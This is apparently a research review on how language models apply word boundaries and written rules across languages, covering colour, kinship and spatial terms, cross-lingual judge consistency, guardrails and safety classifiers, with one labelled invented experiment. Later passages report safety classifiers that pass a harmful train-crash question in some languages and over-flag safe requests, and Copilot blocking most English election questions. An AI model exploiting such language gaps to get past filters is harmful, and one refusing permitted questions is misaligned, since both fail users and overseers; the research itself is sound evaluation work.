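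Developers often do not publish how much text they used in each language. Researchers can measure this indirectly by comparing how well a model predicts sentences with the same meaning in different languages. *Apples to Apples?* added up the improbability of whole sentences for the BLOOM models, whose training data is documented. The resulting ranking of four languages matched their shares of that data.

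The predictions partly overlap. A definition helps whether the model knows the word well or poorly, so an improvement does not prove that the cause was a lexical difference. A stronger model may also produce more flips than a weaker one if the weaker one treated *siniy* as an exact synonym of "blue".

Differences in word meaning and differences in speakers' views are the hardest causes to tell apart, because the text in a language reflects both. Suppose speakers of one language object more strongly to jokes about a person's age, and a model trained on their text labels more of these jokes as insults. Its labels would match those of native speakers, the difference would persist in stronger models, and a definition that lists such jokes as insults would remove it. A difference in what the two languages' words for "insult" mean would produce the same results, but in this case the words may mean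 the same thing.

Bilingual people can also help show whether a difference comes from the rule's wording or from speakers' views. If they call a joke an insult under one wording of the rule but not the other, the wordings probably differ in meaning. If they give the same verdict under both wordings while the two wider groups of speakers disagree, a difference in views is more likely. This evidence is imperfect, because people may think of different audiences or customs when they switch languages. The language of the case is another clue, since a joke written in one language might be judged by its speakers' standards even when the rule is in the other.

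### An experiment that separates the causes

An experiment on the folder example could use 300 short descriptions: 100 of dark blue folders, 100 of light blue and 100 of red. The rule and the description would each be in English or Russian, giving four combinations. Researchers would test each combination with the ordinary rule ("every blue folder", with *siniy* in the Russian version) and with a rule that explicitly includes light blue, making eight conditions. Five runs of each condition would produce 12,000 verdicts per model, not counting any rewording or second translation.

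The model gives its verdict without written reasoning, because if it reasoned in English, it might restate *siniy* as "blue". Researchers have mixed languages in similar ways. Some varied the policy language and the response language for guardrails (filters that check text against a written policy). Li and colleagues varied the language of a story and the language of the reasoning about it.

Native speakers also judge the folders that are entirely in their language, and bilingual speakers judge the ones that mix languages. The researchers record how many people choose each verdict so that they do not count a model as wrong on a case where the speakers disagree.

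The table shows invented results for two models. Each figure is the number of light blue folders, out of 100, that received a sticker in a typical run.

| Rule | Case language | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| English | Russian | 99 | 99 | 76 |
| Russian | English | 3 | 5 | 73 |
| Russian | Russian | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| English, defined | English | 100 | 100 | 99 |
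| English, defined | Russian | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Russian, defined | English | 100 | 98 | 78 |
| Russian, defined | Russian | 100 | 99 | 66 |

Suppose that, under the ordinary rule, each model changes 98 of its 300 verdicts between the all-English and all-Russian versions. The models then have the same flip rate, about 33%, but the causes are different.

For model A, 96 of the 98 flips concern light blue folders. Changing the ordinary rule from English to Russian reduces the stickers on these folders from 99.5 to 4.5, averaged over the two case languages. Changing the case language reduces them only from 52.5 to 51.5, averaged over the two rule languages. The people's verdicts follow the same pattern, and the definition brings the count back to at least 98. These results point to a lexical difference, and model A is applying both rules almost perfectly.

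Changing the language of the ordinary rule reduces model B's average from 87 to 66.5, and changing the language of the cases reduces it by a similar amount, from 85.5 to 68. When everything is in Russian, the model puts stickers on 60 light blue folders, although people put them on only two. The definition raises this only to 66, when it should be 100. Suppose model B also makes 2 mistakes on the 200 dark blue and red folders in English and 58 in Russian. No difference between "blue" and *siniy* could explain a sticker on a red folder, so the likely cause is that model B understands Russian poorly.

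The researchers could test that explanation by running the experiment on a stronger model trained on more Russian text. If the mistakes on red folders disappear and the stickers on light blue folders fall towards two under the ordinary Russian rule, a shortage of training text was probably the cause. If the mistakes remain, the researchers should recheck the Russian descriptions, starting with a second translation.

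## Do models use the word boundaries of the language they are asked in?

In the invented experiment, model A put stickers on almost none of the light blue folders under the Russian rule, as Russian speakers would, while model B put them on most. Real models could behave like either. Researchers can study this by asking people and models to name the same things in the same language. They have done so most often with colours.

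### Blue in English and Russian

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of its predecessors on the 330 colours of the World Color Survey. The models received each colour as a hex code, which gives its amounts of red, green and blue (#FF0000 is pure red). The human participants, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, saw the colours on a screen.

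Everyone chose from 15 colour names. The researchers got these names by asking GPT-4 to list 15 basic colours, once in English and once in Russian. They then asked GPT-4 about each colour ten times in each language, shuffling the list each time.

They compared the models with people using the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how similarly two people, or a person and a model, sort the same items into groups. Suppose an English speaker sorts the twelve folders into eight blue and four red, and a Russian speaker sorts them into four *siniy*, four *goluboy* and four red. The folders make 66 pairs. The two speakers agree about a pair if they both put its folders together or both put them apart. They disagree only about the 16 pairs that combine a dark blue folder with a light blue one, so they agree on 50 of 66, or 75.8%. Groups of these sizes would agree on 49.3% of pairs by chance. The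 index then uses the same formula as kappa:

adjusted Rand index = (0.758 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) ≈ 0.52

A score of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

GPT-4 scored 0.59 when compared with English speakers and 0.54 when compared with Russian speakers. The oldest model, GPT-3, scored 0.39 and 0.35. The study's English speakers scored 0.73 to 0.75 when compared with English speakers from an earlier laboratory study. GPT-4 therefore differed noticeably from people in both languages, and only slightly more in Russian.

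The index compares groups and ignores their names. If a model swapped *siniy* and *goluboy* everywhere, its score would not change. The numbers of colours that received each name are therefore useful too. This table counts the colours for which each Russian word was the most common answer:

| Russian word | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
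| *fioletovy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 separated darker blues from lighter ones, as Russian speakers do. It used the two words for about as many colours as people did (51 compared with 55), but *siniy* had a much smaller share. GPT-4 probably drew the line at a darker shade. If so, it would have left stickers off some folders that Russian speakers call *siniy*. We would expect a model using the English category to make the opposite mistake and apply *siniy* too broadly.

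GPT-4 also overused turquoise, which was its most common answer for 46 colours and people's most common answer for 15. Some of these errors may have come from working out what colour a hex code represents, which the human participants did not have to do.

The experiment was also an easy test of the Russian distinction, because the list included both *siniy* and *goluboy*. It does not show whether GPT-4 would have used both words if they had not been on the list.

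### Colour names in more languages

In a later experiment, people and models had to come up with the colour names themselves. In *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked 2,280 speakers of 22 languages to name each colour in the same set with a single everyday word. They asked GPT-4 the same question in every language, 50 times per colour.

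GPT-4 divided the colours differently in different languages, although the researchers had thought that a model trained on text from all over the world might use a single set of colour categories in every language. It tended to use more colour words in languages whose speakers use more. But it used more words than people did overall, so some of its categories were probably narrower than theirs.

People who share a language do not always agree either. The researchers split each language's participants into two halves and compared them. The adjusted Rand index between the halves was 0.61 to 0.80 for most languages, but only 0.42 for Korean and 0.43 for Japanese. A model that scored 0.42 against Korean speakers might therefore agree with them about as well as they agree with one another.

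Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested models that can look at pictures. They showed 957 plain coloured squares to small open models and asked "What would you call this color?" in ten languages. For each language, they listed the "common" terms, meaning those that every model used:

| Language | Common colour terms |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
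| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to training data. They point out that Chinese and English, which are heavily represented in that data, have far more common terms than the other languages. They also argue that if the languages themselves were responsible, related languages should have similar totals, yet Spanish has about twice as many as French, Italian or Portuguese.

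Training data may well be part of the explanation, but these totals are weak evidence about word boundaries. One model that is poor at French can remove a word from the French list even if all the others use it, and the researchers acknowledge that weaker models shrink the lists. The French list does not contain *vert* (green), even though green was the colour the models mentioned most often in French, so the list is not a good measure of their vocabulary. The researchers also did not compare the models' answers in the other nine languages with those of native speakers.

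Models also differ in how they name colours in English. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini named colours much as English speakers do, while Meta's Llama used a simpler system. A model with few colour words in French may therefore also have few in English.

Models also match people better on typical colours than on others, just as people who speak different languages disagree mostly about less typical cases. Molmo, one of the models that Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested, gave the expected English name to 98% of 111 typical colours. On the full set of 330, it agreed with two mathematical models of human colour naming 82% and 83% of the time.

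In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six open models descriptions of colours in several languages and examined the numbers the models computed at each stage of processing. For each pair of languages, they checked whether colours with similar numbers in one language also had similar numbers in the other. The match was best in the early stages and became worse towards the output. This fits the finding that models divide colours differently in different languages, but it does not show that models divide them as native speakers do.

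### Words for relatives

English uses "grandmother" for both a mother's mother and a father's mother, while Hindi has a separate word for each. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five open-weight models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean to 25 kinds of relative. The prompts were in English but stated the exact relationship, such as "father's elder brother", so the models did not have to guess which relative was meant. The share of messages with a correct kinship word ranged from 24% for Llama-3.3-70B to 72% for GLM-5.1.

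Some of the mistakes look as if they come from English categories. For example, GPT-OSS-120B always used the correct Hindi word, *dadi*, for a father's mother, but it also used *dadi* for a mother's mother. Across five matched pairs of relatives, such as the two grandmothers, its accuracy in Hindi was 90 percentage points higher for the paternal relative. The difference for GLM-5.1 was only 3 points.

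The Tamil results give an idea of how much of this could be noise. In four of the five pairs, Tamil speakers use the same word for both relatives, so a model should do about equally well on each. GPT-OSS-120B still had a 30-point difference in Tamil. Its 90-point difference in Hindi is much larger, so it probably reflects confusion between the two sides of the family.

The model might have turned "mother's mother" into the English word "grandmother" and then translated that as *dadi*. But it might instead have used *dadi* because the word is more common in Hindi text, in which case English didn't cause the mistake.

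Many of the other failures had little to do with word boundaries. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet, so all of them counted as wrong. The scoring program looked only for words on a fixed list, so it would also have rejected a regional word missing from it. About half of the failed messages contained another kinship word on the list, as we would expect if the model had confused two relatives.

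Pardasani and Singh also gave two of the models a multiple-choice test. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right word from four options 91% of the time, but it wrote the right word in only 36% of its messages about the same relationships. The 36% may understate how well a model can check text against a rule, since checking does not require writing the word. But the 91% may overstate it, because the researchers did not deliberately choose words for similar relatives as the wrong options. A model could often reject "nephew" for "mother's mother" even if it could not distinguish the two grandmothers.

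### Words for where things are

Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to describe the position of one object relative to another, such as a cup on a table, in 23 languages. For each of seven languages, they compared its answers on 71 pictures with those of at least 13 speakers. In all seven except Korean, the model's word matched that of at least one speaker for more than 90% of the pictures. This standard is generous, because matching one speaker's unusual answer is enough.

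The model's answers were less typical in some languages. In Spanish, it chose *en*, which can mean "in", "on" or "at", for 41 of the 71 pictures. Spanish speakers often chose a more specific word, such as *sobre* (on) for the cup on the table. In Korean, it used a general marker of location for 15 pictures, where speakers often used verbs, such as one meaning "fitted on" for a ring on a finger.

English categories do not explain the Spanish result. The prompt gave an English word for every picture as a reference, and English separates "in" from "on", but the model still preferred *en*, which covers both. *En* can describe a cup on a table, so the model was not wrong about what the word covers. It might therefore apply a Spanish rule containing *en* correctly, even though it uses the word more often than Spanish speakers do.

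The same is true of other naming experiments. The task in them is to choose the word that fits best, whereas applying a rule means deciding whether a particular word fits at all. GPT-4 might call a folder "turquoise" and still agree that it is blue.

The model also scored almost the same without the pictures, when it still had the names of the two objects and the English word for each scene. The results are therefore only weak evidence that it can apply the words to what it sees.

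English had a clearer influence in an experiment on "in front of" and "behind". When a ball lies between the speaker and a tree, English speakers say the ball is in front of the tree. Hausa speakers, in West Africa, more often say it is behind the tree. Tamil speakers agree with English speakers about front and back here, but prefer a convention that swaps left and right.

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) tested GPT-4o on such descriptions in 109 languages. The researchers calculated how far its answers were from each convention, with lower numbers meaning a closer match:

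| Language of the question | English convention | Convention that speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 53.0 |

GPT-4o's answers were closer to the English convention in both languages. The paper suggests this may be because the training data for such models includes many image captions machine-translated from English. The experiment also used machine-translated questions, which could have affected the results. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

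If newer models have the same problem, a good translation will not solve it. Even if "Leave parcels in front of the tree" is translated perfectly into Hausa, a Hausa-speaking courier might leave the parcel on the far side of the tree. A model checking a photograph could then decide the courier had broken the rule. Hausa also allows the English reading, so the safest solution is a rule that depends on neither convention, such as "Leave parcels between the tree and the road."

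### English meanings in other languages

The French word *cravate* means "necktie". The English word "tie" can also mean something used to fasten things. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) gives an example in which a model asked to use *cravate* wrote a French sentence saying that someone "used a necktie to pull the horse's saddle". The sentence is grammatical, but it makes sense only if *cravate* has all the meanings of "tie". The researchers call this *language spilling*, or concept spilling.

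To measure it, they chose 100 English words with many meanings and had GPT-4o translate each into nine languages. They then asked 16 models, in each language, to list five different meanings of the translated word and give three examples of each. A judge model compared the meanings with a dictionary of that language. The *spilling rate* is the share of meanings the judge rejected.

Averaged over the nine languages, the spilling rates ranged from 20% for Apertus-70B to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. Every model had to give five meanings whether or not the word had five, so these rates don't measure how often a model misunderstands a word. If a word has only two meanings, even someone who knows the language perfectly has to invent three, which gives a rate of 60%. Badanin and colleagues therefore use the rates to rank models, reasoning that a better model should give more real meanings before it runs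 out.

Comparing languages is harder, because the 100 translated words may have more meanings in one language than in another, and the dictionaries may differ in quality. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 44% in Spanish but 15% in Italian. All 16 models had rates of at least 33% in Spanish, including those that did well in Italian and Portuguese. The researchers mention the Spanish dictionary as one possible cause. The consistency of the results makes this more plausible, since it seems unlikely that every developer had the same trouble with Spanish.

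The model could have made up a rejected meaning rather than taken it from English. To check, the researchers took rejected meanings from Llama models, translated them into English and had the judge compare them with an English dictionary. About 70% fitted the dictionary. For example, "something used to fasten things" would fail as a meaning of the French *cravate* but pass as a meaning of the English *tie*.

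This is reasonable evidence that English meanings influence the models, but 70% probably overstates how often. The researchers chose English words with many meanings and told the judge to accept close matches, so some invented meanings would have fitted the English word by coincidence. The researchers could have estimated how many by comparing the rejected meanings with the dictionary entries of other English words that have equally many meanings. They also chose Llama models for this check because those models are known to lean towards English, so the share may be lower for other models. And the judge agreed with native speakers only about 77% of the time.

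The test also differs from applying a rule. A school's dress code might say, in French, that every pupil must wear a *cravate*. The context makes clear that this means a necktie, so a model that listed "rope" as its fifth meaning of *cravate* would probably not accept a pupil wearing a rope. The test can also miss smaller differences. A model could correctly define *siniy* as a shade of blue and still apply it to light blue folders.

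### Words like "harm" and "consent"

Rules often depend on words for objects and on abstract words, and there seems to be much less research on how models apply these in different languages. For objects, the human data needed already exist. Kučerová and List (2025), in *Everybody Likes to Sleep*, linked 17 datasets on how people name objects in 30 languages. Researchers could show models the pictures from these datasets and see, for example, whether they use the Chinese *yizi* for the seats that Chinese speakers call *yizi* or for those that English speakers call chairs.

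The nearest evidence on abstract words concerns emotions. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied 19 Korean and 27 English emotion words that have no single-word equivalent in the other language. They used the internal representations of models trained on Korean and English to measure how close each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Words without an equivalent were usually further from their nearest neighbour than other words. Given one word of each kind, a program using these distances could tell which one lacked an equivalent about 81% of the time for Korean words and 76% for English words.

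These models therefore do not simply attach each Korean emotion word to the nearest English one. But the models did not have to use the words in the experiment. A model could represent a Korean word as different from every English word and still apply it to the wrong situations.

Researchers could test which boundary a model uses for words such as "harm", "lie" and "consent". For "harm", they would describe a set of cases in Spanish and ask both Spanish speakers and a model whether each one involves *daño* (harm). English speakers would judge translations of the cases using "harm". The most useful cases would be those on which the two groups disagree. If the model's answers on those cases matched the Spanish speakers' answers, it would be using the Spanish boundary, and if they matched the English speakers' answers, it would probably be using the English one. Without such experiments, a developer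 who translates a rule against causing harm does not know which boundary the model will follow, or whether the two boundaries differ.

### How much comes from English?

Models do not use English categories for everything. The best evidence is that GPT-4 separated *siniy* from *goluboy* in 2023 and divided colours differently across 22 languages. But *siniy* and *goluboy* may be an unusually easy case. They are common words in Russian, which has plenty of training text, and linguists often discuss them in English, so a model could learn about the distinction from English text alone. Success with them is therefore weak evidence that models can handle a less famous distinction in a language with less text.

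The strongest evidence of English influence comes from "in front of", where GPT-4o's answers in Tamil and Hausa followed the English convention. This may be because text rarely makes the convention clear. A Hausa sentence saying that a ball is behind a tree doesn't usually mention where the speaker is standing, so a model can be trained on many such sentences without learning which side is meant. It may then rely on what it has learned from English captions. If this is right, English influence should be strongest for words whose boundaries people rarely explain in writing, and in languages with little text. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would be useful for words that appear in rules, such as "harm", because people rarely write down exactly what they count as harm.

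Many errors fit neither the language's own boundaries nor the English ones. GPT-4 made *siniy* too narrow and turquoise too broad, and Gemini used *en* more often than Spanish speakers do. A developer therefore cannot predict how a model will apply a translated word just by looking up its meaning in both languages. For a word that matters, the developer needs to test the model on cases near the boundary and compare its answers with native speakers' answers.

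## How consistently do models apply a written rule across languages?

Few studies test whether models apply a written rule equally well in different languages. This involves more than choosing a word for a colour or a relative, because a model also has to read the whole rule, compare it with a case and reach a verdict. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention judge models. Only 33 of them used such models to assess text in several languages or in low-resource ones, and most of those relied on a single judge.

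### One policy in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026) directly tests whether a guardrail's verdict depends on the language of its policy. The researchers prepared 30 scenarios in English, with questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot or that officials might use to guide interviews, and made Farsi versions, which a person checked. In one scenario, an Iranian asylum seeker asks whether their parents can send money in cryptocurrency despite sanctions. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) responded to all 60 versions, producing 180 answers.

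The researchers also wrote the policy in both languages. It requires, for example, that answers on medical or legal matters include a clear disclaimer encouraging people to consult a professional, and that answers show awareness of real conditions such as the risk of detention. Three guardrails checked every answer twice, once against each version of the policy. FlowJudge scored answers from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, with higher scores for better compliance. The third, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, only labeled each answer as compliant or non-compliant.

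For FlowJudge and Glider, the researchers counted a change of two or more points and ignored smaller ones, which might reflect minor differences of opinion. For GPT-5-nano, they counted every changed verdict and averaged three runs. The table shows how often the result changed when only the policy's language did:

| Model that wrote the answers | FlowJudge | Glider | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
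| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 40% | 13% |
| Mistral Small | 1.7% | 53% | 21% |

FlowJudge looks far more consistent than Glider, possibly only because it was lenient. Its average scores for the different sets of answers ranged from 4.2 to 5.0, while a human annotator's ranged from 3.6 to 4.5. If a guardrail gives almost every answer a 4 or a 5, its scores can rarely differ by two points.

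The two-point threshold also misses a shift in FlowJudge's scores. For Mistral Small's 30 English answers, the average score was 4.20 under the English policy and 4.86 under the Farsi policy. Only one of Mistral Small's answers changed by two points or more, so most of the rise must have come from one-point changes, and more than half of the 30 scores must have changed.

Glider's averages were between 1.3 and 2.6 on its scale of 0 to 4, so its scores had room to rise or fall. They were lower under the Farsi policy for five of the six sets of answers (three models, each answering in two languages). Random variation would probably not have lowered them so consistently. In its explanations under the Farsi policy, Glider often criticised answers for names and terms that did not appear in them, and once assumed that the user was Syrian although the question mentioned no nationality. These mistakes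 look more like poor understanding of Farsi than a real difference between what the English and Farsi words cover.

GPT-5-nano found violations in 18 of the 90 English answers under the English policy and in 7 under the Farsi policy. It found violations in 11 of the 90 Farsi answers under the English policy and in 13 under the Farsi policy, so neither policy language made it stricter on both sets of answers.

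Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers ran FlowJudge and Glider only once under each policy. They ran GPT-5-nano three times but didn't report how much its results varied between identical runs.

Some verdicts were also partly guesses, because the policy requires accurate information and the guardrails could not look anything up. When the models gave different deadlines for appealing against a rejected asylum claim in Italy, FlowJudge still praised an answer as factual. Mozilla's follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), describes a session in which 35 conference participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search, and the verdicts were the same 90% of the time. The session did not measure the effect of the policy's language.

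The experiment also had only one human annotator, a researcher who speaks fluent Farsi and has worked on refugee issues. The annotator scored each answer once, assuming that the two policies mean the same thing. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Farsi and English speakers would disagree, for example about what counts as a "clear" disclaimer. It also cannot show which answers were borderline, because several people would have to judge the same answer.

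### Checking whether an answer is correct

Other studies use a simpler rule, which is to accept an answer if it is correct. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu had five models judge answers from five tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving maths problems, translating, summarising and continuing a conversation. Together, the tasks covered 25 languages. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for use in many languages. Each model judged answers as correct or incorrect and, separately, graded them from 1 to 5. The instructions were always in English, so only the language of the material changed.

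Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, which suggests very poor consistency. The individual results average lower, at about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

Much of this comes from the choice of answers. Fu and Liu needed answers that matched across languages, so they used the correct ones supplied with each dataset. The right verdict was therefore always "correct". As with the examiners who passed nearly every dog, such one-sided verdicts can produce a low kappa even when few of them change. The observed agreement can be worked out from the accuracy and kappa that Fu and Liu report:

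| Judge and task | Answers judged correct | Agreement between two languages | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 98% | about 96% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | about 79% | 0.54 |

GPT-3.5 had a much lower kappa even though its verdicts changed far less often. If it had judged half the answers correct and half incorrect, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

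But some of the inconsistency was real. Llama 3.3 judged 79% of the answers about passages to be correct, and its verdicts in two languages agreed about 69% of the time. At that rate of "correct" verdicts, chance alone would have produced 67% agreement. On the maths problems, its verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, meaning they agreed almost no more often than expected by chance.

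Fu and Liu also gave GPT-4o a detailed description of each grade instead of a short general scale. This lowered its kappa on the passage questions from 0.32 to 0.22 and made almost no difference on translations. A longer rule therefore does not always make a model more consistent, although this was a small test of one model.

### A newer comparison in 23 languages

In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) asked each judge about the correct option and one incorrect option for 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. Half of the correct verdicts were therefore "yes" and half "no", which makes kappa much easier to interpret.

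They compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev gives a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, and it costs between 1/61 and 1/31 as much to use as GPT-6.1.

| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa across 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
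| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

Jev's agreement with its English verdicts fell to 77.5% in Yoruba but was 96.8% in Albanian, which the study also classes as low-resource. Most changes from the English verdicts were for the worse. In the low-resource languages, 10.5% of verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, and only 1.4% were the reverse.

Jev's new mistakes were mainly accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. It did this in about eight of every 100 verdicts in low-resource languages, compared with about one for GPT-6.1. Qwen's new mistakes were mostly rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English. A developer therefore can't assume that every judge becomes more lenient in a language it knows less well.

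Liu and colleagues also translated Jev's instructions into the language of each question. Across 22 languages, its accuracy changed only from 89.4% to 89.2%, which suggests that English instructions work about as well as translated ones for this task. But individual verdicts could have flipped in both directions without changing the average much, and the researchers did not repeat the test with GPT-6.1 or Qwen. The instructions also contain few words whose exact scope matters, because Jev only has to judge whether an option is the right answer to an exam question, and each question has one right answer.

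### Why 0.3 and 0.95 do not show a trend

Newer models are probably more consistent, but the change in kappa from about 0.3 in 2025 to 0.95 in 2026 is poor evidence of it. The 2025 study used only correct answers, which lowers kappa, and it included summaries and translations, for which correctness is a matter of degree. The two studies have no models in common, so neither shows how an older judge would do on the newer test.

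Consistency across languages can vary widely with the material alone. In *When Languages Disagree*, before any training to agree across languages, the judge's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 depending on the dataset.

High consistency on exam questions is also weak evidence that a model would apply a vague rule consistently. An exam question has the same correct option in every language, so if 4% of a judge's verdicts are wrong in each of two languages, the verdicts can differ on at most 8% of cases. A rule such as "be culturally sensitive" has no answer key to limit disagreement this way, so a model could understand every word of it in both languages and still apply it more strictly in one.

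Liu and colleagues also found that vague criteria are much harder to apply. The judges rated answers in 47 languages and regional varieties from 1 to 5 on qualities such as cultural relevance. An answer scored 3 if it was culturally neutral and 4 if it showed understanding of and respect for local traditions. Jev gave the same rating as a person only 36% of the time. The correlation with human ratings was about 0.3 for all three judges, so GPT-6.1 no longer had the advantage it had on exam questions. The answers differed from language to language, so these results do not show how often a rating would change if only the language changed.

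In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) kept the content the same across languages. They gave four judge models professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages, each with a scoring guide in the same language. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew versions received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish versions some of the lowest.

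The researchers found a similar pattern in four reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. These reward models received no written guide, and they gave higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web. When the researchers set one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Two other judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 14 to 33 points.

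The gaps are so large partly because the pass mark was the median score. Many answers probably scored close to it, so a small shift could change their verdicts. Anyone who turns scores into verdicts can have the same problem. However, people would not necessarily disagree about an answer just because it scored near a model's pass mark. The judge models received the guide and the answer in the same language, so the results do not show whether the language of the guide or the language of the answer caused the shift.

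### Reports of human rights violations

In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) changed only the language of the rule. They gave six models 1,000 Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine, written in Russian and Ukrainian, and asked whether each post mentioned a human rights violation. The instructions listed examples, such as killing civilians and destroying civilian property, and excluded attacks on military targets. Professional translators put these instructions into several languages, including Lingala and Burmese, and native speakers checked the translations. The researchers also ran a similar test on 1,000 English news items about attacks on human rights defenders.

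The table gives each model's average F1 score, which combines the share of real violations the model found with the share of its "yes" verdicts that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation across instruction languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.69 | 0.03 |
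| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When given instructions in Lingala or Burmese, Llama and Mistral reported violations in more than 80% of the items that contained none. An organisation using these models could get very different results just by changing the language of its instructions.

Nemkova and colleagues attribute the better models' stability more to how developers trained them to follow instructions than to their size. The evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, because Llama and Mistral were both small, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and their developers had also trained them to follow instructions. The study also doesn't show that downloadable models are unreliable in general, since anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.

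DeepSeek's F1 score varied little across instruction languages, but its verdicts in every other language differed significantly from its English ones. The paper calls such differences negligible in practice for the better models. They may be negligible for estimating how many violations a set of posts contains, but they matter more when each verdict determines whether someone investigates a report.

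GPT-4o was similarly stable on average when it sorted privacy policy passages into categories. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), its scores varied by only about three percentage points across the 24 official languages of the European Union, and on one dataset it did slightly better in Romanian and Croatian than in English. Its English F1 scores were above 0.9, so the categories were probably clear in most cases. The result is encouraging for rules with clear categories, but it does not show how consistently GPT-4o sorts passages that could reasonably fit two categories.

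### Filters for harmful content

OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard models to label text under whatever policy a developer supplies, so they seem well suited to testing one rule in many languages. The multilingual evaluation in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) used exam questions in 14 languages. With the most reasoning, the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these scores do not directly measure how well the model classifies text under a policy.

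Exam scores are probably a poor substitute for testing how well a model applies policies. In a separate test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model classified each text under several policies at once, and it got all of them right for only 46% of the texts. That standard is stricter than answering one question, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a model can do well on exam questions and still often make mistakes with policies. The published results don't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy equally well in Spanish and Yoruba, in either clear or borderline cases.

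Many other safety classifiers use fixed categories of harm instead of a user-written policy. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tested five of them in 18 languages, and all five detected harmful requests better in some languages than in others. For example, a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian classified a question about how to make a train crash as harmful in English but safe in Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese.

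Classifiers can also mistake safe requests for harmful ones. Vajjala tested two versions of Granite Guardian on a dataset that includes safe requests, and both flagged them too often. The gap between their accuracy on harmful and safe requests was especially large in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. The study's other three datasets contain only requests labelled harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would seem perfectly accurate on them.

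Products already in use can also behave differently across languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often Microsoft's Copilot chatbot blocked questions about elections. It blocked 93% of questions about European Union elections when they were asked in English and 23% when they were asked in Greek. For United States elections, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. The paper suggests missing data, a technical oversight or an unclear decision by Microsoft as possible causes. Microsoft may therefore have applied different rules in different languages, rather than a model having misapplied a single rule.

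### Cases that people could judge either way

Two of these studies give examples that look borderline. One of the Telegram posts that Nemkova and colleagues used reports that a missile strike "also hit Zaporizhzhia region". The instructions count the destruction of civilian property as a violation but not the destruction of military targets, and the post does not say what the missile hit. The dataset labels it a violation. In every instruction language, either all the commercial models or both small models disagreed with that label.

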